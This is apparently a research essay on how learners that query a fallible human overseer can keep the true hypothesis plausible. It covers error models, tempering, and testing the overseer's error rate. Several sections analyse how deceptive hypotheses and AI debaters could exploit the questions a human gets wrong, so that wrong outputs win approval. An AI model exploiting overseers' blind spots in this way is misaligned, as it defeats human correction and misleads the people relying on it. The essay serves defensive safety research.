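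Ville's inequality limits the chance that a supermartingale that never goes below zero will ever reach a given level. For example, a gambler who starts with €2, cannot go into debt, and has no bets available that are favorable on average has at most a 2% chance of ever reaching €100. If the gambler goes home on reaching €100, the expected amount at the end is at least €100 times the chance of getting there, and it can't be more than the €2 at the start.

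The reciprocal of the truth's weight starts at 1/w, where w is the truth's prior weight. The truth's weight falls to the threshold α only if the reciprocal reaches 1/α. By Ville's inequality, the probability that this ever happens is at most (1/w)/(1/α) = α/w. So the truth stays in the plausible set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, the same bound as in Theorem 2. With w = 0.2 and α = 0.001, the probability that the truth ever leaves the set is at most 0.5%.

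The central step appears in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009), which studies a learner that chooses its own yes/no questions to find the right hypothesis quickly. Its Lemma 2 states that the total odds against the truth form a supermartingale for any sequence of questions, provided the assumed error rate is at least as high as an upper bound on the real one. The paper says this condition keeps the update from being "overly aggressive". Combining the lemma with the plausible set is a derivation, not a published theorem, but it closely follows the proof of Theorem 2. In that proof, the true hypothesis's probability for each answer appears both as the chance that the answer occurs and in a denominator, so the two cancel. They no longer cancel when the human departs from the true hypothesis, and the argument relies instead on the condition that η is at most η̂.

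The condition lets her errors depend on the question, her mood or earlier answers, and it lets an adversary choose the invoices. But her error probability η, given the past, has to be at most η̂ on every query, and a low average doesn't guarantee this. Suppose she is wrong on 1% of queries overall but on 30% of large demands that look urgent. A deceptive hypothesis that differs from the truth only on those demands gains or loses weight only there, so her accuracy on ordinary invoices doesn't reduce its weight. With η̂ = 10%, each query about such a demand multiplies its odds against the truth by 2.78 on average.

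Persistent errors are the extreme case. For the duplicate invoices that the manager always pays, η is 1, so no assumed error rate below one half is high enough.

### Assuming too many errors or too few

Suppose the human is wrong on 5% of disputed questions. If the designer assumes 10%, F is 0.95 × 1/9 + 0.05 × 9 = 0.56, and the guarantee holds by a wide margin. If the designer assumes 1%, F is 0.95 × 1/99 + 0.05 × 99 = 4.96, and the proof fails at its first step. The table also gives the mean change in the natural logarithm of the rival's odds, which describes a typical run.

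| Assumed error rate η̂ | Expected factor F | Mean change in log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.96 | −4.14 |
| 2% | 2.47 | −3.50 |
| 5% | 1.00 | −2.65 |
| 10% | 0.56 | −1.98 |
| 20% | 0.44 | −1.25 |
| 40% | 0.71 | −0.36 |

In a typical run, the rival's odds fall at every assumed rate, and they fall fastest at 1%, where the expected factor is worst. Over ten disputed questions, there is a 60% chance that she answers all ten correctly, which at η̂ = 1% shrinks the rival's odds by a factor of about 10²⁰. The rival's odds still grow about nine-million-fold on average, but almost all of that average comes from the one run in ten trillion in which she answers all ten incorrectly.

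In such runs, the bound itself can fail, not just its proof. Suppose the truth and one rival start with equal weights and disagree on every question, and set α = 10⁻⁵. The guarantee then allows at most a 1 in 50,000 chance of losing the truth. With η̂ = 1%, the learner keeps asking until right answers lead by three, which removes the rival, or wrong answers lead by three, which removes the truth. If each answer is independently wrong with probability 5%, the standard gambler's ruin formula gives a 1 in 19³ + 1, or 1 in 6,860, chance of removing the truth. That is about seven times what the guarantee allows. With η̂ = 10%, the lead has to be six, and the chance falls to 1 in 47 million.

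If the assumed error rate η̂ is too high, the guarantee still holds, but the learner needs more queries because each answer moves the weights less. If η̂ is too low, the learner needs fewer queries but may discard the true hypothesis more often than the guarantee allows. A designer who is unsure of η should choose a higher η̂, although the learner would learn almost nothing from each answer if η̂ were near one half.

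### More than two possible answers

With more than two possible answers, a total error rate below the assumed one isn't enough. Suppose the program asks which of six departments to charge for an invoice. The designer assumes a 10% error rate and spreads it evenly, so the right department gets 90% and each of the five wrong ones gets 2%. The manager is wrong only 5% of the time, but when she is wrong, she always picks Sales Asia instead of Sales Europe.

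The true hypothesis predicts Sales Europe, and a rival predicts Sales Asia. The rival's odds against the truth rise by a factor of 0.90/0.02 = 45 when she answers "Sales Asia" and fall by the same factor when she answers "Sales Europe". Any other answer leaves them unchanged. The expected factor is 0.05 × 45 + 0.95/45 = 2.27, which is well above 1 even though she makes only half the errors the designer allowed for.

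The same calculation gives the general condition. Write P(r) for the real probability of the right answer and P(b) for that of some wrong answer b, and let q(r) and q(b) be the probabilities that the true hypothesis gives them. If the errors are spread evenly, as here, then the expected factor for a rival that predicts b is at most 1 exactly when

$$\frac{P(b)}{P(r)} \;\le\; \frac{q(b)}{q(r)}.$$

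In the example, the real odds of "Sales Asia" against "Sales Europe" are 1 to 19, while the assumed odds are 1 to 45. The designer can correct the assumed odds by assuming more errors overall. If all her errors could fall on a single department and the designer doesn't know which, each wrong answer needs odds of at least 1 to 19, which makes the total assumed error rate about 21%. If the designer knows which departments people confuse, it is better to shift the assumed errors to those. Giving 6% to the department that looks like the right one and 1% to each of the other four raises the assumed odds to 1 to 15 while keeping the total at 10%.

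In Cohen and colleagues' imitator, each hypothesis assigns its own probabilities to the answers. The true hypothesis already accounts for ordinary slips, so an answer is wrong only if it comes from some other distribution, perhaps because the human misread the question. The expected factor for a rival π against the true policy π_d is the sum of P(a) × π(a)/π_d(a) over all answers a, which is at most 1 if the human follows π_d. If the human even once gives an answer to which π_d assigns probability zero, the true policy's weight falls to zero permanently, as it would under strict elimination. In their travel-agency experiment, a hypothesis could treat a yes/no feature as certain, and by step 1,000 of the run they describe in detail, the posterior favored certainty for three of the twelve features. One wrong answer on any of those three would have eliminated the true hypothesis. Designers can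 avoid this by allowing only hypotheses that give every answer some minimum probability.

### What happens in general when the likelihood is wrong

A model is misspecified when none of its hypotheses gives the distribution that the data came from. A learner that assumes 10% errors when the real rate is 5% has a misspecified model, even if it has the right rule on its list. Jewson (2026) reviews this situation in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*. Under regularity conditions, the posterior settles on the hypothesis closest to the real distribution in Kullback–Leibler divergence. This measures how much worse a hypothesis predicts the data than the real distribution does, as the average difference in the log probability they give to what happened. More data reduces the influence of the prior but generally doesn't fix the misspecification.

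For yes/no answers this is fairly reassuring. The mean change in the log of a rival's odds on a disputed question is

$$-(1-2\eta)\,\ln\frac{1-\hat\eta}{\hat\eta},$$

which is negative whenever the human is right more than half the time. The truth is then the closest hypothesis for any assumed error rate below one half, so the posterior would settle on it if the answers kept coming. A learner that stops asking once the truth falls below a threshold can't rely on that.

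Even simple models can become badly overconfident. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, consider two hypotheses about a coin, one giving heads a probability of 0.2 and the other 0.8. This is the same as a yes/no question with an assumed error rate of 20%. If the coin is actually fair, the tosses provide no information about which hypothesis is better. Yet after n tosses, with probability at least 0.32, one of the two has a posterior weight of about 2^(−√n/2) or less, which is about one in a thousand after 400 tosses. A human who guesses at random on a class of hard questions would have the same effect on a learner that assumes she is right 80% of the time.

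Grünwald and van Ommen also describe the event that the proof has to rule out, which they call "hypercompression". A Bayesian learner's overall prediction is a mixture of all its hypotheses, weighted by belief. If this mixture has predicted the past answers better than the truth did, it has done so by a factor of exactly w divided by the truth's present weight. So the truth's weight falls to α exactly when that factor reaches w/α. If the model is correct, a large factor is very unlikely. The model in their regression experiment was modestly wrong. It assumed equal noise everywhere, but half the data points had no noise and lay exactly on the right curve. After about 90 data points, the mixture had outperformed the best hypothesis by a margin that had a probability below e⁻³⁰ under the model. Ordinary Bayesian updating recovered in some of the experiments, but only after far more data than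 a correct model would have needed.

With infinitely many hypotheses, recovery may never come. Grünwald and Langford, in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, proved this for a learner that assumes the same error rate on every question and estimates it along with the rule. One variant of their construction fits a fallible human well:

- The right rule is on the list and may have any prior weight below 1.
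- On easy questions, 28% of the total, the human is always right and all the rules agree.
- On hard questions, the other 72%, the human is wrong 28% of the time, and every rule except the right one is no better than a coin toss.

Because there are infinitely many coin-tossing rules, at least one will always match every answer so far by chance. If the prior falls slowly enough along the list, that match outweighs the right rule's higher prior, and the learner follows the matching rule until another one replaces it. The learner's predictions disagree with the human's answers on about 36% of questions indefinitely, while the right rule would disagree on 20%. Finite lists do not have this problem in the long run.

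The human's overall error rate in this construction is 20%, and a designer who measured it correctly might set η̂ to that. But the rules disagree only on the hard questions, where she is wrong 28% of the time and the expected factor for a rival is 1.29. Grünwald and Langford note that a version of their result also holds for an error rate fixed in advance. With η̂ fixed at 30%, however, the condition in the derivation above holds on every question, and the true rule remains protected despite the infinite number of rivals. A designer should therefore base η̂ on the kind of disputed question the human gets wrong most often, since her average error rate can be too low.

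### Tempered updates

The usual remedy for a doubtful likelihood is to give the data less influence. In a tempered update, the learner raises every likelihood to a power λ between 0 and 1 before multiplying it by the prior. Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary Bayesian updating, and at λ = 0 the data have no effect.

For yes/no answers, tempering is the same as assuming a higher error rate. A learner with η̂ = 1% multiplies odds by 99 or 1/99 after each answer. With an exponent of λ = 0.5, it multiplies them by the square root of that factor, about 9.95 or 1/9.95, as it would if it assumed an error rate of 9.1%. An exponent of 0.64 raises the assumed error rate from 1% to 5%, since 99 to the power of 0.64 is about 19. Tempering also works for the six departments, where an exponent of 0.77 raises the assumed odds from 1:45 to 1:19. Tempering does not help a hypothesis that gave probability zero to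 something that happened, because zero to any positive power is still zero.

The exponent 0.64 also measures how much protection is left if a designer runs an untempered learner at η̂ = 1% and later finds that the human's error rate was 5%. Each rival's odds raised to the power of 0.64 still form a supermartingale. With N hypotheses of equal prior weight, the chance of ever losing the truth is therefore at most about N × α^0.64, instead of N × α. To keep that chance to 1% with a million hypotheses, α would have to be about 3 × 10⁻¹³ instead of 10⁻⁸. For an infinite list, this calculation may give no bound.

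Earlier work on learning from noisy answers has also used smaller updates. One example is noisy binary search, which looks for a position in an ordered list by asking questions whose answers are sometimes wrong. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) recounts that, in one version of the problem, Karp and Kleinberg multiplied weights by about 1 ± 0.6ε, where ε is the answers' small advantage over a coin toss. The true Bayesian update would multiply them by 1 ± 2ε, so theirs is roughly the Bayesian update raised to the power 0.3.

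The condition on F is a special case of the "central condition" in the theory of tempering, which de Heide, Kirichenko and colleagues (2019) use in *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression*. For probabilities, the central condition requires that the ratio of a rival's probability for the data to the best hypothesis's probability, raised to some power, has an expected value of at most 1 for every rival. At a power of 1, this is the condition that F is at most 1. If the model is correct, the condition holds for every power up to 1, so tempering can't weaken the guarantee that the truth stays plausible. If the model is wrong, a smaller power may restore it. They prove that some positive power works for a standard family of regression models whenever the outcome is one of finitely many classes. For a power below that, the tempered posterior concentrates near the best hypothesis, by an earlier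 theorem. In one of their examples with 50 data points, ordinary Bayesian regression fitted the noise, while an exponent of 0.25 gave excellent results.

These results assume the data points are independent draws from one distribution. That assumption fails when the learner's questions depend on earlier answers or on an adversary. The supermartingale argument doesn't need the assumption, but it does need a small enough exponent on every query.

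Many methods choose the exponent from data. The Safe Bayes method of Grünwald and van Ommen tries several exponents and compares how well hypotheses drawn from each tempered posterior would have predicted the next data point. In the regression experiment, it chose about 0.4, while fitting the exponent by ordinary Bayesian methods failed badly. Jewson and *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (2026) list other methods, some of which choose the exponent so that the posterior's uncertainty matches how much estimates would vary over repeated samples.

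All of these methods fit the exponent to data the learner already has. A deceptive hypothesis that has agreed with the truth on every question so far doesn't affect the fit, and the human's answers to old questions may look almost free of errors. The fitted exponent could then be close to 1 when the first disputed question arrives. That question might be about a €90,000 demand, which she is far more likely to get wrong than anything she has answered before. To keep the guarantee, the designer needs an upper limit on her error rate for questions of that kind before the learner asks one.

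## Measuring errors on the questions the learner asks

Suppose the invoice program first runs as a trial. The office manager decides 1,000 invoices herself, and the program only records which ones it would have asked her about. An audit later finds 20 errors in her decisions. The program would have asked about 40 of the invoices, and 12 of the errors are among them. Her error rate is 2% overall but 30% on the invoices the program would have asked about.

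A designer who relied on the overall figure would set the assumed error rate, η̂, to 2%. With a real rate of 30%, each query would then multiply a rival's odds against the truth by 0.7 × 0.02/0.98 + 0.3 × 0.98/0.02 = 14.7 on average. The guarantee that the truth stays plausible holds only if this factor is at most 1.

### Why errors gather in the queries

The program asks only when plausible hypotheses disagree. These hypotheses all fit the manager's past answers fairly well, so they mostly agree about routine invoices. They disagree about invoices her past answers don't settle, which tend to be borderline or unusual, and people often find those hard too.

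The learner's questions can be easy for the human. The €3,000 invoice in the first example divided the hypotheses, but the manager had no trouble with it. Still, a manager with good overall accuracy can have a high error rate on the queries. If she is wrong on a fraction e of all questions and the learner asks about a fraction q of them, her average error rate on the queries can be as high as e/q. Here that is 2%/4%, or 50%. If the program improved until it asked about only 2% of invoices, a manager who is right 98% of the time could answer every query wrongly.

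The error rate on the learner's queries can also rise as it learns, because hard disputes take more answers to settle. With η̂ = 10% and α = 10⁻⁵, a learner with the truth and one equally weighted rival keeps asking until right answers outnumber wrong ones by six, or the reverse. This takes about 7 queries on average if the human is wrong 5% of the time, and about 32 if she is wrong 45% of the time. A learner that faces one dispute of each kind therefore gets wrong answers to about 38% of its queries, although the average of the two error rates is 25%. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) describes an extreme version called "noise-seeking". In the problems it constructs, the learner is drawn to questions whose answers are close to a coin toss because it queries wherever it is uncertain.

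The 30% figure is too optimistic when some hypotheses are deceptive. Suppose 10 of the 40 queries concern urgent demands from unfamiliar accounts, and the manager gets 6 of those wrong. Her error rate is then 60% on the urgent demands and 20% on the other 30 queries. A deceptive hypothesis that differs from the truth only on urgent demands will tend to gain weight from her answers, and no η̂ below one half can prevent this. A hypothesis that models her well enough to predict her answers may also predict her mistakes. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) expects a similar problem in safety research done by AI agents, where optimization pressure concentrates mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. The designer therefore needs the manager's highest foreseeable error rate on any kind of question the learner might ask.

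### Evidence from human annotators

Most of the evidence comes from active learning, in which a program chooses the examples that people label for it. In *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*, Baum and Lang reported good results in simulated tests of a neural-network learner that makes up its own questions. Then in 1992 they reported on an attempt to have people answer its questions about handwritten digits. According to *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997), the learner typically asked about something like a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7. People gave very inconsistent answers, and the attempt failed.

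A program that takes its questions from real invoices won't invent blurs, but real questions can be borderline too. In *Investigating the Effects of Selective Sampling on the Annotation Task*, Hachey, Alex and Becker studied a committee of two models, which is close to a very small plausible set. Two astrophysics PhD students separately marked the names of instruments, celestial objects and spectral features in 1,000 randomly chosen sentences from astronomy abstracts. Where the models disagreed more, the students also agreed less with each other and generally took longer per word. The correlation with the students' agreement was weak, ranging from −0.09 to −0.15 across three measures of model disagreement. Agreement is also only a rough guide to accuracy, since both students can make the same mistake.

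Totakura, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations*, could check answers against known labels. They paid crowd workers to classify 3,000 texts from each of three collections, with nine or ten workers per collection. They then compared texts picked at random with texts about which a classifier was most uncertain, in both cases using a randomly chosen worker's answer. Their counts give these shares of texts that the worker got wrong or declined to label:

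| Collection | Random texts | Most uncertain texts |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 29% | 34% |
| Consumer complaints | 28% | 33% |
| Film plots | 43% | 50% |

All three differences are in the same direction, but none is reliable by itself because each batch had about 20 texts and the number of correct answers typically varied by two or three between batches.

The workers could also decline to answer, and on average they declined for 7.9% of the consumer complaints. *Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention* (Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan, 2026) replayed these refusals to test a learner that treats a refusal as evidence about the right classification rule. At the two largest query budgets, this learner made fewer errors on average than one that only allowed for the chance of getting no answer. At the smallest budget, simply querying the texts whose classification was most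 uncertain worked better.

The increases in the table are much smaller than the jump from 2% to 30% in the invoice example. But the crowd workers were wrong so often to begin with that their error rate could not have risen fifteenfold, and an expert who rarely errs has more room to get worse. The classifiers also weren't deceptive, so none of them was deliberately picking questions the workers would get wrong.

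Other studies rely on simulated errors. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) describes noisier labels on uncertain examples as typical, but in its semi-synthetic experiment, only 9.6% of worker-example pairs had real answers, and a fitted noise model supplied the rest. In *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, Uy (2026) simulated errors that become more likely as examples get harder, and tested whether they do harm only because the learner receives more wrong answers or also because of which examples are mislabeled. On one of three datasets, these errors reduced the benefit of querying uncertain examples more than uniform errors did at six of eight noise rates. The other two datasets showed no such effect. When the learner received the same average share of wrong answers under both kinds of error, hard-case errors did no detectable extra harm.

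That result is about average accuracy. Where the errors fall matters more for a learner that must never rule out the true hypothesis. Uy's advice to measure the errors in the answers the learner actually receives, as well as the error rate across all examples, applies in both cases.

### People checking AI answers

A human overseer may have to judge an AI system's output instead of answering from scratch. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in some outputs of an AI judge of teaching videos, then had experts check its outputs. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct outputs. At these rates, if 1% of outputs were wrong, experts would misjudge 10.5% of all outputs but 56% of the wrong ones. The 56% is the relevant figure because a deceptive hypothesis can succeed only if the human approves a wrong output.

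*Can we trust the judge* proposes modelling human judges with signal detection theory, which measures separately how well judges tell good outputs from bad ones and how readily they object. In the standard version of the theory, the *EduPanel* rates imply that experts with the same ability but no bias towards approval would catch about 71% of the errors and object to 29% of the correct outputs. So part of the 56% may come from reluctance to object, which could be easier to change than ability.

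More research by the human doesn't necessarily help. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, recruited 106 freelancers to judge a language model's answers to 48 two-choice questions about law, surgery and translation from Lojban, a constructed language. After looking things up online, the participants were more confident in the model's answers, even when those answers were wrong. In a preliminary experiment with 192 people, the model alone got 75% of such questions right, while people who could consult it got 69%.

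Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study in which people working with a model had beaten both the model alone and unaided people. They suspect that participants often gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise deferred to the model. If the office manager did this with an AI assistant, she would copy its mistakes on the invoices she found hardest. Her answers would then add weight to a hypothesis that made the same mistakes.

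### What different error models assume

To estimate errors on future queries from a measured error rate, the designer must make an assumption about how errors arise. Learning theorists use several models of these errors. In the table, η(x) is the probability that the human answers question x wrongly.

| Error model | Assumption about η(x) | What the designer must find out |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random noise | The same for every question | One average rate |
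| Bounded noise (Massart) | Varies, but never exceeds a limit below 1/2 | The limit |
| Noise growing near the boundary (Tsybakov) | Can approach 1/2 as questions get closer to the boundary between yes and no | How fast it rises |
| Persistent error | 1 on some questions, however often the learner asks | Which questions those are, or how many |

If noise were uniform, the manager's overall error rate of 2% would also apply to the queries. The trial contradicts that assumption, because there were 12 errors among the 40 queries and uniform noise would have produced about one.

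Massart noise is the closest match to the condition in the proof, which needs η to be at most η̂ on every query. Under Massart noise, an adversary may choose the error rate for each question as long as it stays below a limit, and the designer can set η̂ to that limit. This is a strong assumption. It means no question fools the human more than half the time, but the planted errors in *EduPanel* fooled experts 56% of the time.

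Boundary noise fits the blurs between 5 and 7. *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* (Yan, 2016) describes a version in which the error rate at distance Δ from the boundary is below 1/2 by at least some multiple of Δ^β. If β is 1 and the error rate is exactly 1/2 − Δ, it is 10% at a distance of 0.4, 40% at 0.1 and 49% at 0.01. A fixed η̂ below 1/2 then covers only questions beyond a certain distance from the boundary. The model also misses some of the most dangerous cases. The €90,000 demand has no order behind it, so it is far from the boundary of the order rule, but it could still fool a manager in a hurry.

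In the same version, the human may also decline to answer, and declines more often near the boundary. If this rate rises steadily towards the boundary, Yan's algorithm can use the rise to locate it without relying on the noisy answers. A designer should therefore let the human say "I don't know" and count those replies separately, because forcing a guess would turn useful information into errors.

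People who decline to answer a kind of question may later start answering it. Huang, Li and colleagues' *Active Learning with Oracle Epiphany* builds on studies in which people put off a group of similar hard cases and then suddenly decided how to treat them all. In its example, someone sorting web pages about basketball is unsure about pages selling jerseys until she settles on a rule. If her rule is wrong, she goes from declining to label those pages to consistently mislabeling them, so an earlier test no longer reflects how she answers.

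Angluin and colleagues model persistent errors by letting an adversary choose which questions get wrong answers. They limit the total size of the set of those questions, whereas the other models limit a probability. The manager's duplicate invoices would be such a set.

### Systematic error in debate

The UK AISI post on debate assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions. It leaves open whether these are the questions people normally receive or the ones they receive once the AI debaters have learned to play well. The post warns that the two sets may be very different, because debaters could steer towards strange questions that are rare in normal life, almost all of which people get wrong. A low error rate on normal questions would then offer no protection.

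The designer can at least run the trained debaters to see which questions they lead to, and can do the same for the invoice program's queries. But the designer still won't know how often people get those questions wrong, so the limit ε remains an assumption.

Another difficulty, raised by a commenter on the post, is that the human answers that bear on one claim may be a tiny fraction of all answers. If the errors can fall anywhere, they can all fall on those answers, so a small ε doesn't make the answers about that claim reliable.

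### Estimating the queried error rate

A designer can combine these lessons into a test procedure:

1. Run the learner without letting it act, record every question it would ask, and sort the questions into kinds. For invoices, the kinds might depend on the amount, the urgency and whether the supplier is new.
2. Add kinds that never came up in the trial but that a deceptive hypothesis could exploit, such as large demands from unfamiliar accounts. *Can we trust the judge* mentions a proposal to train one AI to find flaws in another's answers that a human judge might miss. A similar search could look for invoices that fool the manager.
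3. For each kind, collect test questions whose right answers the designer knows from another source, such as a later audit. Hide them among the real queries, in the same format and under the same time pressure.
4. Repeat some questions after the human has had time to forget them.
5. Give a sample of the questions to a second expert who works separately and, if possible, has more time and better records.
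6. Work out an upper limit on the error rate for each kind, and set η̂ at least as high as the largest.

The repeats help separate random slips from persistent errors. *Consistency is Key* (2023) notes that studies of annotation seldom report whether annotators agree with their own earlier answers, although such measures are common in fields like physiotherapy. If the manager's errors were independent slips at a rate η, her two answers to a yes/no question would differ with probability 2η(1 − η). If she gets 30% of the hidden questions wrong, independent slips would make her contradict herself on 42% of the repeats. If she does so on only 10%, most of her errors are persistent. She might always get a quarter of the questions wrong and slip on about 7% of the others.

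A second expert can expose persistent errors that only the first makes, even when the correct answer is unknown. When two people disagree on a yes/no question, exactly one of them is wrong, so if they disagree on 20% of the questions, their error rates must add up to at least 20%. But agreement sets no upper limit on their error rates, because both can make the same mistake. All ten workers mislabelled 89 of the 3,000 news articles that Totakura and colleagues used. If ten workers each made independent errors a quarter of the time, they would all mislabel the same article about once in a million. One of the 89 articles reported that currency traders were pessimistic about the dollar. Its official category was "World", but nine workers chose "Business" and one chose "Sports", so a majority vote would have chosen the wrong category.

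### How many test questions are enough

If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on p of about 3/n, with 95% confidence. To certify an error rate of at most 1%, the designer needs about 300 tests with no errors. One error raises the requirement to about 475 tests, and two raise it to about 630.

These numbers apply to each kind of question separately. If the designer wants 95% confidence that the limits for five kinds all hold, each kind needs about 460 error-free tests, or 2,300 in total. The program in the trial would have asked only 40 real queries, so the testing would take far more of the manager's time than the queries.

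It may be better to certify a higher rate and accept that the program learns less from each answer. Thirty tests without an error support a limit of about 10%. But if she got 12 out of 40 wrong, as in the trial, the 95% upper limit would be about 44%. With η̂ at 44%, each answer would change the odds by a factor of only about 1.3.

The calculation also assumes that the test questions are a random sample of the kind the learner will ask. This assumption can fail as easy disputes disappear or the human changes her habits, so the designer has to keep testing while the learner runs.

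### What the tests cannot show

Even a perfect score on 300 tests limits only the average error rate for that kind of question. The manager could still be wrong every time on one invoice in a hundred, and a deceptive hypothesis that differs from the truth only on those invoices would gain weight with each query. Dividing the questions more finely helps only if the designer thinks of the right division.

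The tests also can't measure errors on questions with no known answer. An audit may eventually show whether the company owed a payment, but there may be no such check on whether a novel safety argument is sound. Questions with known answers may also be easier, since someone was able to settle them. A designer could measure how the error rate rises with difficulty on questions with known answers and extend the trend to the rest, but no test can confirm that the trend continues.

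## Budgeting queries when errors are random

If the office manager's mistakes are random, enough answers will still show which hypothesis is right. Suppose she answers each query wrongly with probability η, independently of her other answers, and η is below one half. The true hypothesis then fails to match her answers at a rate of η. A rival that disagrees with it on a fraction D of the questions fails to match them at a rate of

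$$\eta + (1-2\eta)\,D,$$

because the rival does worse on the disputed questions and equally well on the rest. The truth keeps the best expected record, so a learner can still pick the rule that fits best, as Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains.

A learner needs more answers when errors are random. In a noise-free KWIK problem, a learner that says "I don't know" on an input receives the correct answer and can reuse it whenever that input recurs. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (2021) notes that relying on a single answer in this way fails once answers may be noisy. The number of answers the learner then needs depends mainly on how far η, the probability that an answer is wrong, is below one half.

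### What noise costs a KWIK learner

Li and colleagues gave query bounds for three noisy problems. In the table, ε is the tolerance within which every prediction must fall, δ is the allowed probability of a failed run, and Õ omits logarithmic factors.

| What the learner must predict | Queries without noise | Queries with noise |
|---|---|---|
| How often one coin lands heads | 1 | (1/2ε²) ln(2/δ) |
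| The probabilities given by the right one of k models | k − 1 | order of (k/ε²) ln(k/δ) |
| A linear function of d variables | d | Õ(d³/ε⁴) |

The coin could represent the manager's decision on one kind of invoice, which she pays with some fixed probability. The learner says "I don't know" a set number of times, then predicts the average it has seen. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent observations strays from its expected value, gives the number of queries. With 95% confidence, an estimate within five percentage points requires 738 answers, and one within one point requires about 18,400. The number of queries grows as 1/ε², where ε is the allowed error, because the random error in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of observations.

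For the second problem, Diuk, Li and Leffler (2009), in *The Adaptive k-Meteorologists Problem*, imagine a newcomer to a town with k weather forecasters. Each morning every forecaster gives a probability of rain, and each evening the newcomer sees only whether it rained. Waiting for the same conditions to recur doesn't work, because an adversary may choose the inputs and never repeat one. The algorithm compares the forecasters with each other instead:

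1. If all remaining forecasts lie within ε of each other, predict the midpoint between the highest and the lowest.
2. Otherwise say "I don't know" and see whether it rains.
3. For every pair of forecasters who differed by at least ε/2, add that day's squared errors to their running totals.
4. Once a pair has differed on enough days, on the order of (1/ε²) ln(k/δ), drop the one with the larger total.

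Suppose one forecaster is exactly right and another is off by g every day. The second forecaster's squared error is larger by g² on average, but the daily difference in squared error varies at random by up to about g. After n days the expected total difference is ng², while the random variation has grown only to about g√n. The difference clearly exceeds the random variation once n is well above 1/g², which is where 1/ε² comes from. For two models, ε = 0.1 and δ = 5%, the proof sketch by Li and colleagues gives about 3,300 queries. Flemotomos (2018), in *The "Knows What It Knows" Learning Model and Extensions*, proves the result in full but uses a looser limit on the daily variation, and gets about 13,100.

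Strehl and Littman's algorithm for linear functions fits the data by least squares. It asks for help unless earlier inputs were numerous enough, close enough to the new one and suitable for such a fit. With ten variables and ε = 0.1, noise raises the number of queries given by the table's formula from 10 to 10 million, not counting the hidden factors. Li and colleagues left open whether a general method could convert any noise-free KWIK learner into one that tolerates noise.

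All three bounds also assume that the true hypothesis is on the list. In *Agnostic KWIK Learning and Efficient Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, Szita and Szepesvári (2011) dropped this assumption and found that learning can be much slower, even on simple problems.

An imitator needs to know the manager's probabilities to within ε, but a learner that seeks the right answer only needs to know which answer is right. The manager pays with probability 1 − η if "pay" is right and η if "refuse" is right. These probabilities differ by 1 − 2η, which takes the place of ε. The difference is 0.8 at an error rate of 10% and 0.1 at 45%, so its inverse square rises from about 1.6 to 100.

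### How much one answer is worth

The cost of ruling out a single rival follows from the weight update. Assume for now that the learner knows the error rate, so that η̂ = η. A right answer then adds ln((1 − η)/η) to the logarithm of the truth's odds against the rival, and a wrong one subtracts it, so each disputed question adds on average

$$(1-2\eta)\,\ln\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}.$$

The unit of evidence is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. Suppose the true hypothesis starts with a millionth of its rival's weight and must end with a million times its rival's weight. Its odds must grow by a factor of 10¹², which takes 27.6 nats.

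| Error rate η | Evidence per disputed question | Disputed questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.76 nats | 16 |
| 30% | 0.34 nats | 82 |
| 45% | 0.020 nats | 1,377 |

These are averages. At an error rate of 30%, about one run in twenty needs more than 120 questions.

A learner can overcome even a very bad prior with few questions, as long as the human is right most of the time. Increasing the prior's disadvantage from a factor of a million to a factor of a trillion requires only 50% more questions, while raising the human's error rate from 30% to 45% requires 17 times as many.

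Assuming an error rate above the real one increases the number of questions needed. If the manager's real rate is 30% and the designer sets η̂ to 44%, the upper limit from the trial run, the same dispute takes about 290 questions instead of 82. More testing beforehand could therefore save questions later.

A threshold can further increase the number of questions. If the true hypothesis has a prior weight of one in a million, the threshold α must be well below that, say 10⁻⁹, to keep the chance that the hypothesis ever drops out to at most 0.1%. The learner then keeps asking until the rival hypothesis has less than a billionth of the weight, which takes about 20, 102 and 1,721 questions at the three error rates.

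### Rivals that deviate one at a time

If many deceptive hypotheses are wrong about different rare questions, the learner has to rule them out one at a time. With a human who never errs, each takes one query, which produces the term ε/δ in the query count of Kosoy's algorithm. Here ε is the largest total prior weight that deceptive hypotheses can have, and δ is the smallest prior weight that the truth can have. Their ratio was 1,000 in the earlier example.

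With random errors, each of the 1,000 deceptive hypotheses may survive several disputes. Kosoy's algorithm would delete the truth after one wrong answer, so this example uses a learner that lowers hypotheses' weights instead and keeps a plausible set. Every deceptive hypothesis has the same prior weight as the truth, and α is 10⁻⁵, so the truth drops out with probability at most about 1%. The learner can rule out a rival for good only when right answers on the rival's disputed questions outnumber wrong ones by a required lead. Each question adds 1 − 2η to the lead on average, so the expected number of queries is the required lead divided by 1 − 2η.

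| Error rate η | Lead needed | Queries per rival | Wrong answers per rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 3.1 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 6 | 7.5 | 0.75 |
| 30% | 14 | 35 | 10.5 |
| 45% | 58 | 580 | 261 |

At first, while many rivals share the weight, a smaller lead is enough to drop a rival from the plausible set, but that rival can return as the others lose weight. The learner makes about 7,500 queries in total at an error rate of 10%, 35,000 at 30% and 580,000 at 45%, compared with 1,000 when the human never errs.

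A wrong hypothesis that rarely differs from the correct one also takes a long time to rule out. If the two differ on one question a month, the human has to stay available for about seven months at an error rate of 10%, nearly three years at 30% and 48 years at 45%.

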